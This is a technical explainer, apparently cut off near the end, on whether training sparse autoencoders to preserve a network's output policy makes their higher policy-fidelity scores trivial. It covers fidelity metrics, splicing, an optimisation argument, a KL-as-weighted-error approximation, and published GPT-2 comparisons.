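# Does training a sparse autoencoder on policy fidelity make its higher policy-fidelity score trivial?

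## What does a policy-fidelity score measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to find out what it represents. The SAE takes the list of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer, rewrites it as a few active "features", and approximates the original numbers from them. Researchers hope that a person can understand each feature on its own, which is rarely possible with the raw numbers. SAEs come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by breaking their computations into parts. Most of the work has been on language models, but more recent work also studies networks that play games or control robots.

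The numbers an SAE rebuilds never quite match the originals. One way to test how much the difference matters is to put the rebuilt numbers back into the network and see whether its output changes. For a network that acts, the output is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over actions in a given state. A language model also has a policy if each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) counts as an action. Policy fidelity is how closely the output after the substitution matches the output before it. Papers measure this in several ways and under several names, and the measures can disagree. A more basic worry is that some SAEs are trained to make this match as close as possible, so it is not obvious what we can learn about them from a high score.

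### Features and sparse codes

The network's activation at each layer is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers. Interpreting it one number (one "neuron") at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but only a few features are present on any one input, so the interference stays tolerable.

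If that is right, an activation should be approximately a sum of a few directions out of a long list. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a feature direction of length one, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ says how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues, for example, fitted up to 131,072 features to a layer of 512 neurons. The full set of directions is the dictionary. The SAE has to find the dictionary and also a rule for which entries to use, and it does this with an encoder and a decoder:

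$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the feature directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

These equations don't force most of the $f_i$ to be zero. The older method encourages this by adding an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, to the training loss. Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of active features per input, but a count has no useful gradient, so they use L1 instead. The L1 penalty also pushes feature values below their correct values, an effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a single feature whose correct value is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss $(1-f)^2 + f$ is lowest at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE outputs half the correct value even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction.

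The other method is TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied to language models up to GPT-4. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and zeroes the rest. The experimenter sets L0 directly, without a penalty, which makes it much easier to compare two SAEs at equal sparsity.

Equal sparsity matters because allowing more active features easily raises any fidelity score. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation. Dictionary size matters too. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, since it could keep one dictionary entry per activation.

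### Splicing

Putting the reconstruction back into the network is called splicing. For one input it goes like this:

1. Run the network normally and record its output distribution, $p$.
2. Take the activation $x$ at the layer where the SAE sits.
3. Encode and decode it to get $\hat{x}$.
4. Overwrite $x$ with $\hat{x}$.
5. Run the remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, and record the new output distribution, $q$.

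Policy fidelity compares $p$ with $q$ over many inputs. Step 4 removes the error $x - \hat{x}$, so the later layers receive only what the features captured. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) also splices in the full reconstruction when testing fidelity. When editing individual features, however, it adds only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation, which keeps the part the SAE missed. With no edit, this second procedure leaves the network unchanged, so the match would be perfect whatever the quality of the SAE.

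### The measures, and how they disagree

**KL divergence** compares the whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to actions that are likely under $p$. **Top-action agreement** is a cruder measure, the share of inputs on which $p$ and $q$ have the same most likely action. Both are standard in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses the two measures to define fidelity.

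Consider one state with three actions, and two SAEs that distort the policy differently.

| | Left | Right | Wait | KL from original | Same top action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | |
| Spliced, SAE A | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.003 | No |
| Spliced, SAE B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.695 | Yes |

For SAE A the sum is $0.50\ln(0.50/0.46) + 0.45\ln(0.45/0.49) + 0 \approx 0.0417 - 0.0383 = 0.0034$. For SAE B it is $0.50\ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.45\ln(0.45/0.05) + 0 \approx -0.294 + 0.989 = 0.695$, about two hundred times as much. So A scores far better on KL, while B scores better on agreement. Which one did less damage depends on how the agent chooses actions from its policy. If it always takes the most likely action, A has changed its behaviour in this state and B hasn't. If it samples, A has barely changed its behaviour, while B has nearly stopped it from going right.

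(KL is also not symmetric. Swap $p$ and $q$ and SAE B's figure drops to 0.419. Stanton and colleagues put the original first, as above; several of the SAE papers write the spliced distribution first. A KL figure needs its direction stated.)

**Loss recovered** is the usual score for language models. It starts from cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and places the spliced model on a scale between two reference points. In the form that Rajamanoharan and colleagues give,

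$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{spliced} - CE_{original}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{original}}$$

where $CE_{zero}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. An SAE that always outputs zeros gets 0%, and a perfect one gets 100%. The trouble is the bottom of the scale. Zeroing a whole layer's activation can wreck a model so thoroughly that almost anything looks good next to it. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4. The same spliced model was only as good at predicting text as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some papers avoid the scale and just report the increase in cross-entropy.

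Cross-entropy compares the spliced model's predictions with the text, whereas KL compares them with the original model's predictions. The spliced model could predict some tokens better and others worse, and so have the same loss as the original but a clearly different policy.

**Explained variance of the logits** works on the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, use it for networks that play bargaining and card games. They first subtract the mean score over the allowed actions, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and an SAE shouldn't lose marks for that. With $\ell_i$ for the centred logits in state $i$, $\hat{\ell}_i$ for their reconstruction and $\bar{\ell}$ for the average over states,

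$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\ell_i - \hat{\ell}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\ell_i - \bar{\ell}\|^2}$$

A score of one means no error. The score is sensitive to changes in actions that the policy almost never takes. If splicing in the autoencoder moves an action's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, its logit falls by 6.9 relative to the others, which is a large squared error, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000006.

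**Success over a whole episode** is the most demanding test, at least for agents. The SAE stays spliced in at every step while the agent acts, and the score is how often the agent completes the task. The measures above usually score states one at a time, whereas in a full episode an early mistake takes the agent to states it would not otherwise have visited, and later mistakes add to the error. Jin and colleagues ran this test on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At layer 16 their SAE explained 0.999 of the variance in the activations, but splicing it in cut the robot's success rate from 68.0% to zero. They attribute this to OpenVLA picking each movement from 256 discrete bins per dimension, so that small errors lead it to pick the wrong bin. The failed runs typically collapsed into near-zero movements and stayed there. A second robot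 model, π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer they tested.

π0.5 isn't immune, though. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3% with SAEs that worked on an average over its 50 action tokens, again with more than 95% of the variance explained. They also report a gentler measure, the cosine similarity between action vectors, which tracks how closely two sets of movements point the same way regardless of whether the task gets done.

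Strictly speaking, task success doesn't measure fidelity, because a spliced agent might finish the task by a different route. It would then score well on success and badly on agreement with the original agent. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) made this criticism of methods that distil an agent into readable rules. The methods selected for reward, and the resulting rules explained decisions that the original agent had not made.

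So the claim that "policy fidelity improved" is incomplete without the measure used, because an SAE could plausibly improve on one measure and get worse on another.

### Two things to train for

Most SAEs learn by minimising reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. A policy-trained SAE has the same encoder and decoder, and replaces the first term with the mismatch in outputs:

$$L_{reconstruction} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

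$$L_{policy} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second kind for language models, commonly called an "end-to-end SAE". With a TopK encoder, the $\lambda$ terms disappear and only the first terms differ. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this setup, with the same sparsity on both sides, to keep the comparison fair.

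Training passes a gradient backwards from the loss to the weights, and the gradient takes a different path for each of the two losses. The reconstruction gradient is $2(\hat{x} - x)$ at $\hat{x}$, and it goes back through the decoder and then the encoder. It never enters the larger network, so researchers can compute the activations in advance, store them and shuffle them.

The gradient of the policy loss is $q - p$ at the spliced logits. It passes back through every layer between the output and the SAE and reaches $\hat{x}$ as $J^{\top}(q - p)$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. It then reaches the decoder and encoder. The layers after the SAE are frozen, so their weights don't change, but their derivatives determine which errors in $\hat{x}$ affect the SAE's training. An error that doesn't change the output produces no gradient, however large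 it is. The layers before the SAE only supply $x$ in either case.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reports that the longer path requires two forward passes per step plus a backward pass through the model, typically about four times the compute of ordinary SAE training.

Some SAEs are trained on both reconstruction and output terms. Karvonen takes an SAE already trained on reconstruction and finishes its training on a half-and-half blend of the two. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose SAE minimises reconstruction error, an L1 penalty and the squared error of a small linear layer that predicts the agent's action logits from the sparse code. The output term's gradient reaches this SAE through the added linear layer rather than the agent's own later layers. The SAE is still trained with the agent's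 outputs as a target, so any conclusion about policy-trained SAEs partly applies to it.

### The objection

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations alone. The features might have captured patterns in the text that the model didn't use, but they noticed that they could check this by looking at a feature's effect on the model's output. This effect was independent evidence because the loss didn't include the output. For example, one feature was active on Arabic script, and removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

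A policy-trained SAE loses this independence, at least for the output as a whole. Braun and colleagues asked whether their method was subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They answer that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a decent reason for choosing the loss, but the resulting score is not evidence that the choice was right.

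Testing on new examples doesn't help either, because the problem is objective leakage, meaning that the score measures the same quantity that training minimised. New examples guard only against data leakage, where an SAE scores well because it has seen the test inputs before.

Suppose two SAEs have the same architecture, dictionary size, sparsity and training budget, but one was trained to minimise KL divergence and the other to minimise squared error. If the optimiser works, the policy-trained SAE should have the lower KL divergence because that was its training target, whether its features are meaningful or an unreadable mix that happens to push the output the right way. The other SAE should likewise have the lower squared error, and nobody would take that as proof that its features are better.

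## When does the higher score follow from the objective alone?

Someone who calls the policy-trained SAE's higher score "trivial" could mean three different things:

- the policy-trained SAE had to come out ahead, so the sign of the gain is guaranteed
- the size of the gain tells us nothing
- the gain tells us nothing about the features

These three claims need separate arguments, and not all of them hold. The claim about the sign can be proved, but only for an ideal case. The claim about size is mostly wrong. The claim about features is right if the gain is our only evidence.

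### The ideal case

Fix an architecture, a dictionary size and a sparsity level, for example TopK with $k = 32$, and consider every SAE of that kind, meaning every possible setting of the weights. Also fix the distribution of inputs. Each SAE $\theta$ then has an average policy mismatch and an average reconstruction error:

$$P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)\big], \qquad R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat{x}_\theta\|^2\big]$$

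Let $\theta_P$ be the SAE with the lowest $P$ of all, and $\theta_R$ the one with the lowest $R$. Since $\theta_R$ is one of the SAEs that $\theta_P$ had to beat,

$$P(\theta_P) \le P(\theta_R).$$

The same reasoning gives $R(\theta_R) \le R(\theta_P)$. The two SAEs tie on $P$ only if $\theta_R$ also minimises the policy mismatch, for instance because $k$ is large enough for perfect reconstruction.

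The inequality would hold for lookup tables or any other family of functions with adjustable weights, so the sign of the gain is poor evidence about an SAE's features. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the policy-trained SAE will almost certainly score higher whether or not its features are meaningful.

The guarantee is weaker for SAEs that use an L1 penalty instead of TopK. These minimise $P + \lambda S$, where $S$ is the average sum of the feature activations. The minimiser has the lowest $P$ among SAEs whose $S$ is no larger than its own, because another SAE with lower $P$ and no larger $S$ would have a lower total. But researchers usually match SAEs on L0, and an SAE with the same L0 and stronger activations could have a lower $P$. Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty and compared SAEs at equal L0,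 so the guarantee doesn't cover their comparison. This may matter little in practice, and the problem doesn't arise with TopK.

### What breaks the guarantee

Nobody ever has $\theta_P$. Training runs for a limited number of steps on a limited sample and stops at some other SAE, $\hat\theta$. Suppose the optimiser gets within $\eta$ of the lowest possible loss on the sample, and suppose that for every SAE of this kind the loss on the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average. Then

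$$P(\hat\theta) \le P(\theta_P) + \eta + 2\varepsilon.$$

The two $\varepsilon$ terms allow for the sample making $\hat\theta$ look better than it is and $\theta_P$ look worse. So $\hat\theta$ is certain to beat a rival only if the rival's mismatch exceeds the best possible mismatch by more than $\eta + 2\varepsilon$. If this gap is small, imperfect optimisation or too little data can reverse the ranking. We don't know $\eta$ for any real SAE, because measuring it would require finding the best one.

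This seems to happen. Karvonen trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, with 500 million tokens each and the same data in the same order. With 160 active features, plain reconstruction training did as well as training on KL and reconstruction together, or slightly better, when the score was the increase in cross-entropy. Karvonen speculates that squared error is a simpler objective to optimise and is good enough when so many features may be active. The bound above fits with this: with many active features both SAEs should have small errors, so there is less of a gap to protect the policy-trained one. Reconstruction training even went without its usual advantage of shuffled activations here. (In networks that play games, Xiao and Wilson also found SAEs that lost on logits despite training on them.)

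**Mixed losses** do less harm than one might expect. Suppose $\theta_M$ minimises $R + \alpha P$, with some positive weight $\alpha$. Then

$$R(\theta_M) + \alpha P(\theta_M) \le R(\theta_R) + \alpha P(\theta_R),$$

and $R(\theta_R) \le R(\theta_M)$ by definition, so $P(\theta_M) \le P(\theta_R)$. With perfect optimisation, the mixed SAE still can't lose to the reconstruction-trained one on policy mismatch. It can only lose to an SAE trained on policy mismatch alone, and the loss may be small. When Karvonen tried both on Gemma-2-2B, the validation loss was virtually the same, while the KL-only version had clearly worse squared error.

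The argument doesn't cover every mixture. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs on KL plus the squared error at all *later* layers, excluding the SAE's own layer. Training could lower such an SAE's policy fidelity to match those layers more closely, and the step that used $R(\theta_R) \le R(\theta_M)$ no longer helps. In theory, this SAE should also never beat a KL-only SAE on KL. But at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, it did slightly better on cross-entropy, which rose by 0.039 instead of 0.043, with an L0 of 17.9 against 18.6. The difference is tiny, and any of the departures above could explain it: an L1 penalty, imperfect training, or a score that isn't quite the training loss.

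**A different measure** breaks the guarantee outright. Take cross-entropy. If $t(a)$ is the true probability that token $a$ comes next in the text, then splicing raises the expected cross-entropy by

$$\sum_a t(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \sum_a \big(t(a) - p(a)\big)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The last sum is zero if the original model's predictions are exactly right, and otherwise it can be positive or negative. For a good language model, KL and cross-entropy will usually rise and fall together, but the SAE with the lowest KL need not have the lowest cross-entropy.

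A guarantee about average KL on ordinary text also doesn't extend to any particular task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) compared pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair was trained on squared error alone. The other had an extra loss term for preserving linear readouts, the predictions that a newly fitted linear model could make from the activations. On 2,048 new sequences of ordinary text, the SAE with the extra term had the lower output KL in all three pairs, by 1% to 2.6%. On prompts where the model has to work out which of two named people receives something, it was less accurate in all three pairs, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. Neither SAE was trained on KL, but the same limit applies to SAEs that are.

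**Shifted states** matter most for agents. The inequality covers one distribution of inputs, normally the states that the original agent visits, and a spliced agent soon leaves that distribution. If the spliced agent chose a different action in 1% of states, independently at each step, only $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ of its 200-step runs would contain no different action. Jin and colleagues trained their robot SAEs on runs of the unmodified policy, which would contain few examples of the stalls that the spliced policy fell into. Training the same SAEs on KL over the same states would not fix this.

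### KL divergence as a weighted squared error

We can tell from the inequality which SAE scores higher, but not what it does differently. For small errors, we can work that out with a two-step formula.

Start at the logits. Let $z$ be the original logits and $z + \delta$ the spliced ones. Writing out the softmax gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p_a \ln p_a - \sum_a p_a (z_a + \delta_a) + \ln \sum_a e^{z_a + \delta_a}.$$

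The slope of this with respect to $\delta$ is $q - p$, which is zero when there is no error. There is no linear term, then, and the leading term is quadratic. Its second derivative at zero error is $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, the Fisher information of the output distribution, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as the logits move. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim p}(\delta_a).$$

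*IO-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, derives the quadratic form this way. Equivalently, KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each action weighted by its probability. So a uniform shift of the logits adds nothing to KL, and a change to the logit of a rarely taken action adds almost nothing.

In the earlier example with three actions, the formula is very accurate for small errors but about a third too high for the large one. For SAE A, which barely changed the policy, it gives 0.00336, and the exact KL is 0.00337. For SAE B, which nearly stopped the agent from going right, it gives 0.93, and the exact KL is 0.695.

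Now go back through the layers. Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the error in the activation, and let $J$ be the matrix of logit derivatives from before, called the Jacobian. For small errors $\delta \approx Je$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} \big(J^{\top} F J\big)\, e.$$

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) derive this for transformers in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains why $\delta \approx Je$ can ignore the curvature of the later layers here. The curvature enters the second derivative multiplied by the slope $q - p$, which is zero at zero error. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that reversing the arguments of KL gives the same quadratic term. For SAE A, KL is 0.0034 in both directions.

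Reconstruction error is also a squared error, $e^{\top} e$, but it counts errors equally in every direction. Policy training weights them by $J^{\top} F J$, which depends on how strongly the later layers carry each direction to the output and how much the output distribution responds. To a first approximation, policy training is therefore reconstruction training with different weights, which change from input to input.

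Some directions have a weight of zero. If the agent has $A$ possible actions, $J^{\top} F J$ has rank at most $A - 1$, because $F$ ignores a uniform shift of the logits. With four actions and an activation of 512 numbers, at most three directions in any given state carry a cost at this order, and errors in the other 509 are nearly free. (The costly directions differ between states, so an SAE can't find three once and forget the rest.)

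A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so counting outputs gives no such limit. But Mudarisov and colleagues measured the weights directly, on models of up to about nine billion parameters. They nudged activations by equal amounts along high-weight directions and along the rest. Nudges along the high-weight directions raised KL by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap typically widened towards the end of the network. The effective number of output-sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the width of the activation.

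In their tests, the approximation predicted the actual KL best for the smallest nudges and generally got worse as the nudges grew. The errors of a sparse SAE may well be outside the range where it is accurate, so it is better for explaining which errors policy training penalises than for calculating the score. It also doesn't carry over to cross-entropy against the actual next token, which usually has a nonzero slope at zero error and therefore a linear term. In their experiments, the linear term alone predicted the change in cross-entropy about as well as the linear and quadratic terms together.

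### Two directions and room for one

A small example shows how much of a score gap the weights can produce by themselves. An activation has two independent directions, with variances 4 and 1. The later layers multiply the first direction by 1 and the second by 3 on the way to the logits, and the two directions affect orthogonal combinations of logits. The dictionary has room for only one direction, which it reproduces perfectly, and it drops the other.

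The activation variances are 4 and 1, which total 5. Multiplying a quantity by $g$ multiplies its variance by $g^2$, so the logit variances are $4 \times 1^2 = 4$ and $1 \times 3^2 = 9$, which total 13.

| Direction kept | Activation variance explained | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| High variance (4, multiplied by 1) | 4/5 = 80% | 4/13 = 31% |
| High gain (1, multiplied by 3) | 1/5 = 20% | 9/13 = 69% |

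An SAE trained on reconstruction keeps the high-variance direction, while one trained on the logits keeps the high-gain direction. If all actions are about equally likely, KL is proportional to the squared error of the centred logits, so training on KL also keeps the high-gain direction. Each SAE scores much higher than the other on its own objective, and on the logits, the logit-trained SAE's score is more than double the other's.

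The example stipulates both directions, so they are equally real. Neither SAE has found a better feature, and the result follows from four numbers without any training.

The example also shows that the size of the score gap is informative. Replace the gain of 3 with a variable $g$. When $g$ is below 2, the high-variance direction also contributes most to the logit variance, so both SAEs keep it and the gap is zero. At 3 the gap is 38 percentage points. At 10 it is 92 points, because keeping the high-gain direction explains 96% of the logit variance and keeping the other explains 4%. The inequality allows all of these gaps. The size of the gap therefore measures how far the directions that vary most in this network differ from the directions that affect its output most. This is useful to know about the network, but it doesn't measure the quality of the features. In a real experiment, the size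 also depends on how well each SAE trained.

If training works, the policy-trained SAE scores close to the best that any SAE of its size and sparsity could, which is 69% in the example. A high score proves little, but a poor score after direct training would mean that training failed or that no SAE of this size and sparsity can preserve the policy.

The same arithmetic applies to real networks, which have more than two directions. Xiao and Wilson write a direction's contribution to logit variance as its squared gain times its variance. Deshpande proves a similar result for the readout objective in a simplified setting that limits the number of directions instead of requiring sparsity. The objective ranks directions in the same order as squared error if it treats all readouts alike, but it can rank a low-variance direction above a high-variance one if it puts enough weight on particular readouts.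 Deshpande also constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error and L0, each of which preserves a readout that the other distorts, so matching SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity doesn't determine which readouts they preserve.

### Why new examples don't help

The percentages in the table come from the true variances, so they are what we would measure with unlimited fresh data. Memorised examples therefore can't explain the gap between the SAEs. Testing on held-out data removes data leakage, but it doesn't remove objective leakage, the advantage an SAE gets from being trained on the metric used to score it.

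Standard practice guards only against data leakage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents SAEs for the Qwen3 language models, splits its text into 90% for training and 10% for evaluation and reserves a billion tokens from the same distribution. Testing on new text does not make a metric independent of the training objective. This limit also applies to reconstruction-trained SAEs, since explained variance measures the reconstruction they were trained for.

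One of Deshpande's experiments shows objective leakage without data leakage. Deshpande used synthetic data with known features and designated some low-variance directions as protected. One SAE had an extra loss term for readouts that depend on those directions, and an otherwise identical SAE trained on squared error alone. The test used new examples and new combinations of the protected directions. The SAE with the extra term had lower distortion on these readouts in all ten runs, with a median of 0.133 against 0.176. The preference that the extra term trained into the SAE therefore generalised, but Deshpande notes that the test readouts came from the same protected set as the training ones.

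In the same work's language-model experiments, the quantity in the loss improved every time, while measures outside the loss gave mixed results. On new GPT-2 activations, the readout distortion that the extra term penalises fell by 10.6% to 11.4% in all three pairs of SAEs, at about the same reconstruction error. Output KL fell a little, but accuracy on the two-name task got worse. Deshpande also tried to detect known concepts from five features at a time, using a separate pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, another small language model. The SAE with the extra term scored 0.004 lower on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

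Two other changes to the test help only a little. Testing on a different distribution, such as new levels of a game, usefully checks shifted states, but it still measures the quantity that training minimised. Changing the measure helps only if an autoencoder can do well on the old measure and poorly on the new one. Reverse KL would hardly count, since it has the same quadratic term. Cross-entropy is better, but it isn't much of an independent test for a model that predicts text well.

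### When matching the policy is the goal

A higher policy-fidelity score is still a real success if the researcher wants a simpler stand-in that behaves like the original network, because the score then measures what the SAE is for. In the same way, a video codec's small files are an achievement even though its designers were trying to make files small. Braun and colleagues defend their loss on similar grounds, and this defence doesn't depend on the gain being a surprise. The inequality also implies only that a better SAE exists. Someone still has to train it with reasonable resources, and the Gemma-2-2B result suggests that this doesn't always work.

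Some research has this goal. In circuit analysis, researchers trace an output back to the features that caused it, and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct goes into an "error node" that nobody can interpret. Karvonen notes that this node is often among the largest contributors to the output. An SAE with lower KL should leave less of the behaviour unexplained. A better match is also plainly progress for projects like one Karvonen cites from 2025, which tried to replace whole blocks of a language model with interpretable parts and matched the original's output only about half the time.

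The reply justifies saying that this SAE reproduces the policy more closely with the same number of active features, but not that these are the features the network uses. Braun and colleagues raised the possibility that an SAE reaches the right output by a route through the later layers that the original activations don't take, which is why they tried adding the later-layer terms to the loss. Karvonen and colleagues call a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient. Even in the two-direction example, which SAE is better depends on what it is for. The one that keeps the high-gain direction is better for predicting the agent's next action, but the other may be better for finding out what the agent has stored, including things that barely affect its current choice.

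## How much does training on outputs raise the score in language models?

In three studies, training on outputs usually removed between a fifth and a little over half of the cross-entropy that splicing in the SAE adds to a language model. The studies used different models, kinds of SAE and training methods. All three trained on KL divergence but mainly reported cross-entropy, which usually rises and falls with it.

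The figures below are in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. If splicing raises cross-entropy by 0.1 nats, the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability, as a geometric average over tokens.

### The first end-to-end SAEs

Braun and colleagues switched to KL divergence because they suspected that reconstruction-trained SAEs waste dictionary entries, since a feature can explain much of the variance in the activations but hardly affect the output. This would be harmless if the network used a small, fixed set of features, because an SAE would then find them all. But Bricken and colleagues had seen features split as dictionaries grew, with several narrow features replacing a broad one. Nothing in the reconstruction loss stops the splitting once the distinctions no longer affect the network's output.

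They trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small: one on reconstruction, one on KL alone, and one on KL plus the squared error at all later layers. The SAEs read the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, just before layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero, out of 12). Each SAE started with 46,080 features, 60 for each of the vector's 768 numbers, and trained on about 410 million tokens of web text with an L1 penalty. The evaluation used 500 different sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same collection. These are the runs closest in L0:

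| Layer | Trained on | L0 | Features in use | Added cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reconstruction | 18.4 | 18,000 | 0.101 |
| 2 | KL | 18.6 | 20,000 | 0.043 |
| 2 | KL + later layers | 17.9 | 15,000 | 0.039 |
| 6 | Reconstruction | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| 6 | KL | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| 6 | KL + later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Reconstruction | 74.9 | 28,000 | 0.202 |
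| 10 | KL | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | KL + later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

KL training cut the added cross-entropy by 57% at layers 2 and 6 and by 35% at layer 10. The KL-trained SAE also had fewer active features at layer 10, so the table understates its advantage there. At layer 6, across L0 from 50 to 300, both kinds of output-trained SAE added less than 45% as much cross-entropy as the reconstruction-trained kind.

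We can also compare how many features the SAEs use when they do about the same damage. At layer 6, where both add about 0.145 nats, the reconstruction-trained SAE uses 69.4 active features per token and the KL-trained one uses 27.5. At layer 10, the counts are 162.7 and 62.3, though the KL-trained SAE does slightly more damage.

Braun and colleagues also report that output-trained SAEs need fewer features in total, counting those that activate at least once in 500,000 tokens. This result is weaker. It holds when the SAEs harm the model's performance equally (22,000 features against 41,000 at layer 2, for instance), but at roughly equal L0 the KL-only SAE used more features at two of the three layers. They also found that a higher learning rate lowers the count for any kind of SAE, with little downside up to a point, so the count depends partly on a training setting unrelated to the objective.

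The comparison was fair to the reconstruction-trained SAEs in two ways. Output training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but a larger dictionary or twice the data didn't noticeably improve the reconstruction-trained SAE's trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy. Braun and colleagues also chose the architecture and most training settings to suit reconstruction training, then reused them for the other two kinds of SAE.

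The L1 penalty is a bigger problem. At layer 10, the KL-trained SAE's reconstructions were on average only 15% as long as the original activations, excluding the first token of each text, compared with 91% for the reconstruction-trained SAE. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it (layer normalisation), so a short vector has much the same effect as a long one in the same direction. A KL-trained SAE can therefore reduce its L1 penalty by shrinking all its feature values, without raising its other loss term much. Shrinking them would raise a reconstruction-trained SAE's squared error. Some of the gain may come from reducing the penalty this way rather than from better feature directions. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so the later TopK comparisons are more informative on this point.

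Still, at least one difference was in the directions themselves. At layer 10, the direction along which activations vary most mainly marks the first position in a text and, less strongly, end-of-text tokens. The reconstruction-trained SAE reproduced this direction faithfully. The SAE trained on KL and later layers reproduced it at the first position (a correlation of 0.996 between input and output) but not elsewhere (0.262). In a map of both dictionaries, one region of features pointing away from this direction held 593 features from the reconstruction-trained SAE and two from the other. Braun and colleagues tested the direction by swapping in values from other texts, and describe it as having little functional importance. It is a real-network example of the high-variance, low-gain direction in the earlier two-direction example.

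### The right output by another route

Matching the output doesn't guarantee that the later layers perform their usual computations. For example, an SAE at layer 6 could encode a next-token prediction in a form that passes straight through to the logits. The output could then be about right even though layers 6 to 11 had contributed little. Braun and colleagues worried about subtler versions of this, such as a feature that relies on a transformation in a later layer that the original network never uses, or uses for something else.

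They looked for signs of this by comparing activations at every later layer with and without the SAE. For SAEs that did similar damage to the output, the KL-only SAE had much larger errors at each later layer than the reconstruction-trained one. Part of this difference comes from the shrinkage, since a vector with exactly the right direction but 15% of the right length has an error of $0.85^2 \approx 72\%$ of its squared length. Normalising the activations before comparing them greatly improved the KL-only SAE's figures, but they were still worse than the reconstruction-trained SAE's. The shrinkage itself also does some harm, because later layers add their outputs to the residual stream at the usual size, so a shortened vector makes up less of the total than it should.

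The version with later-layer terms tries to close off these routes. Its loss is

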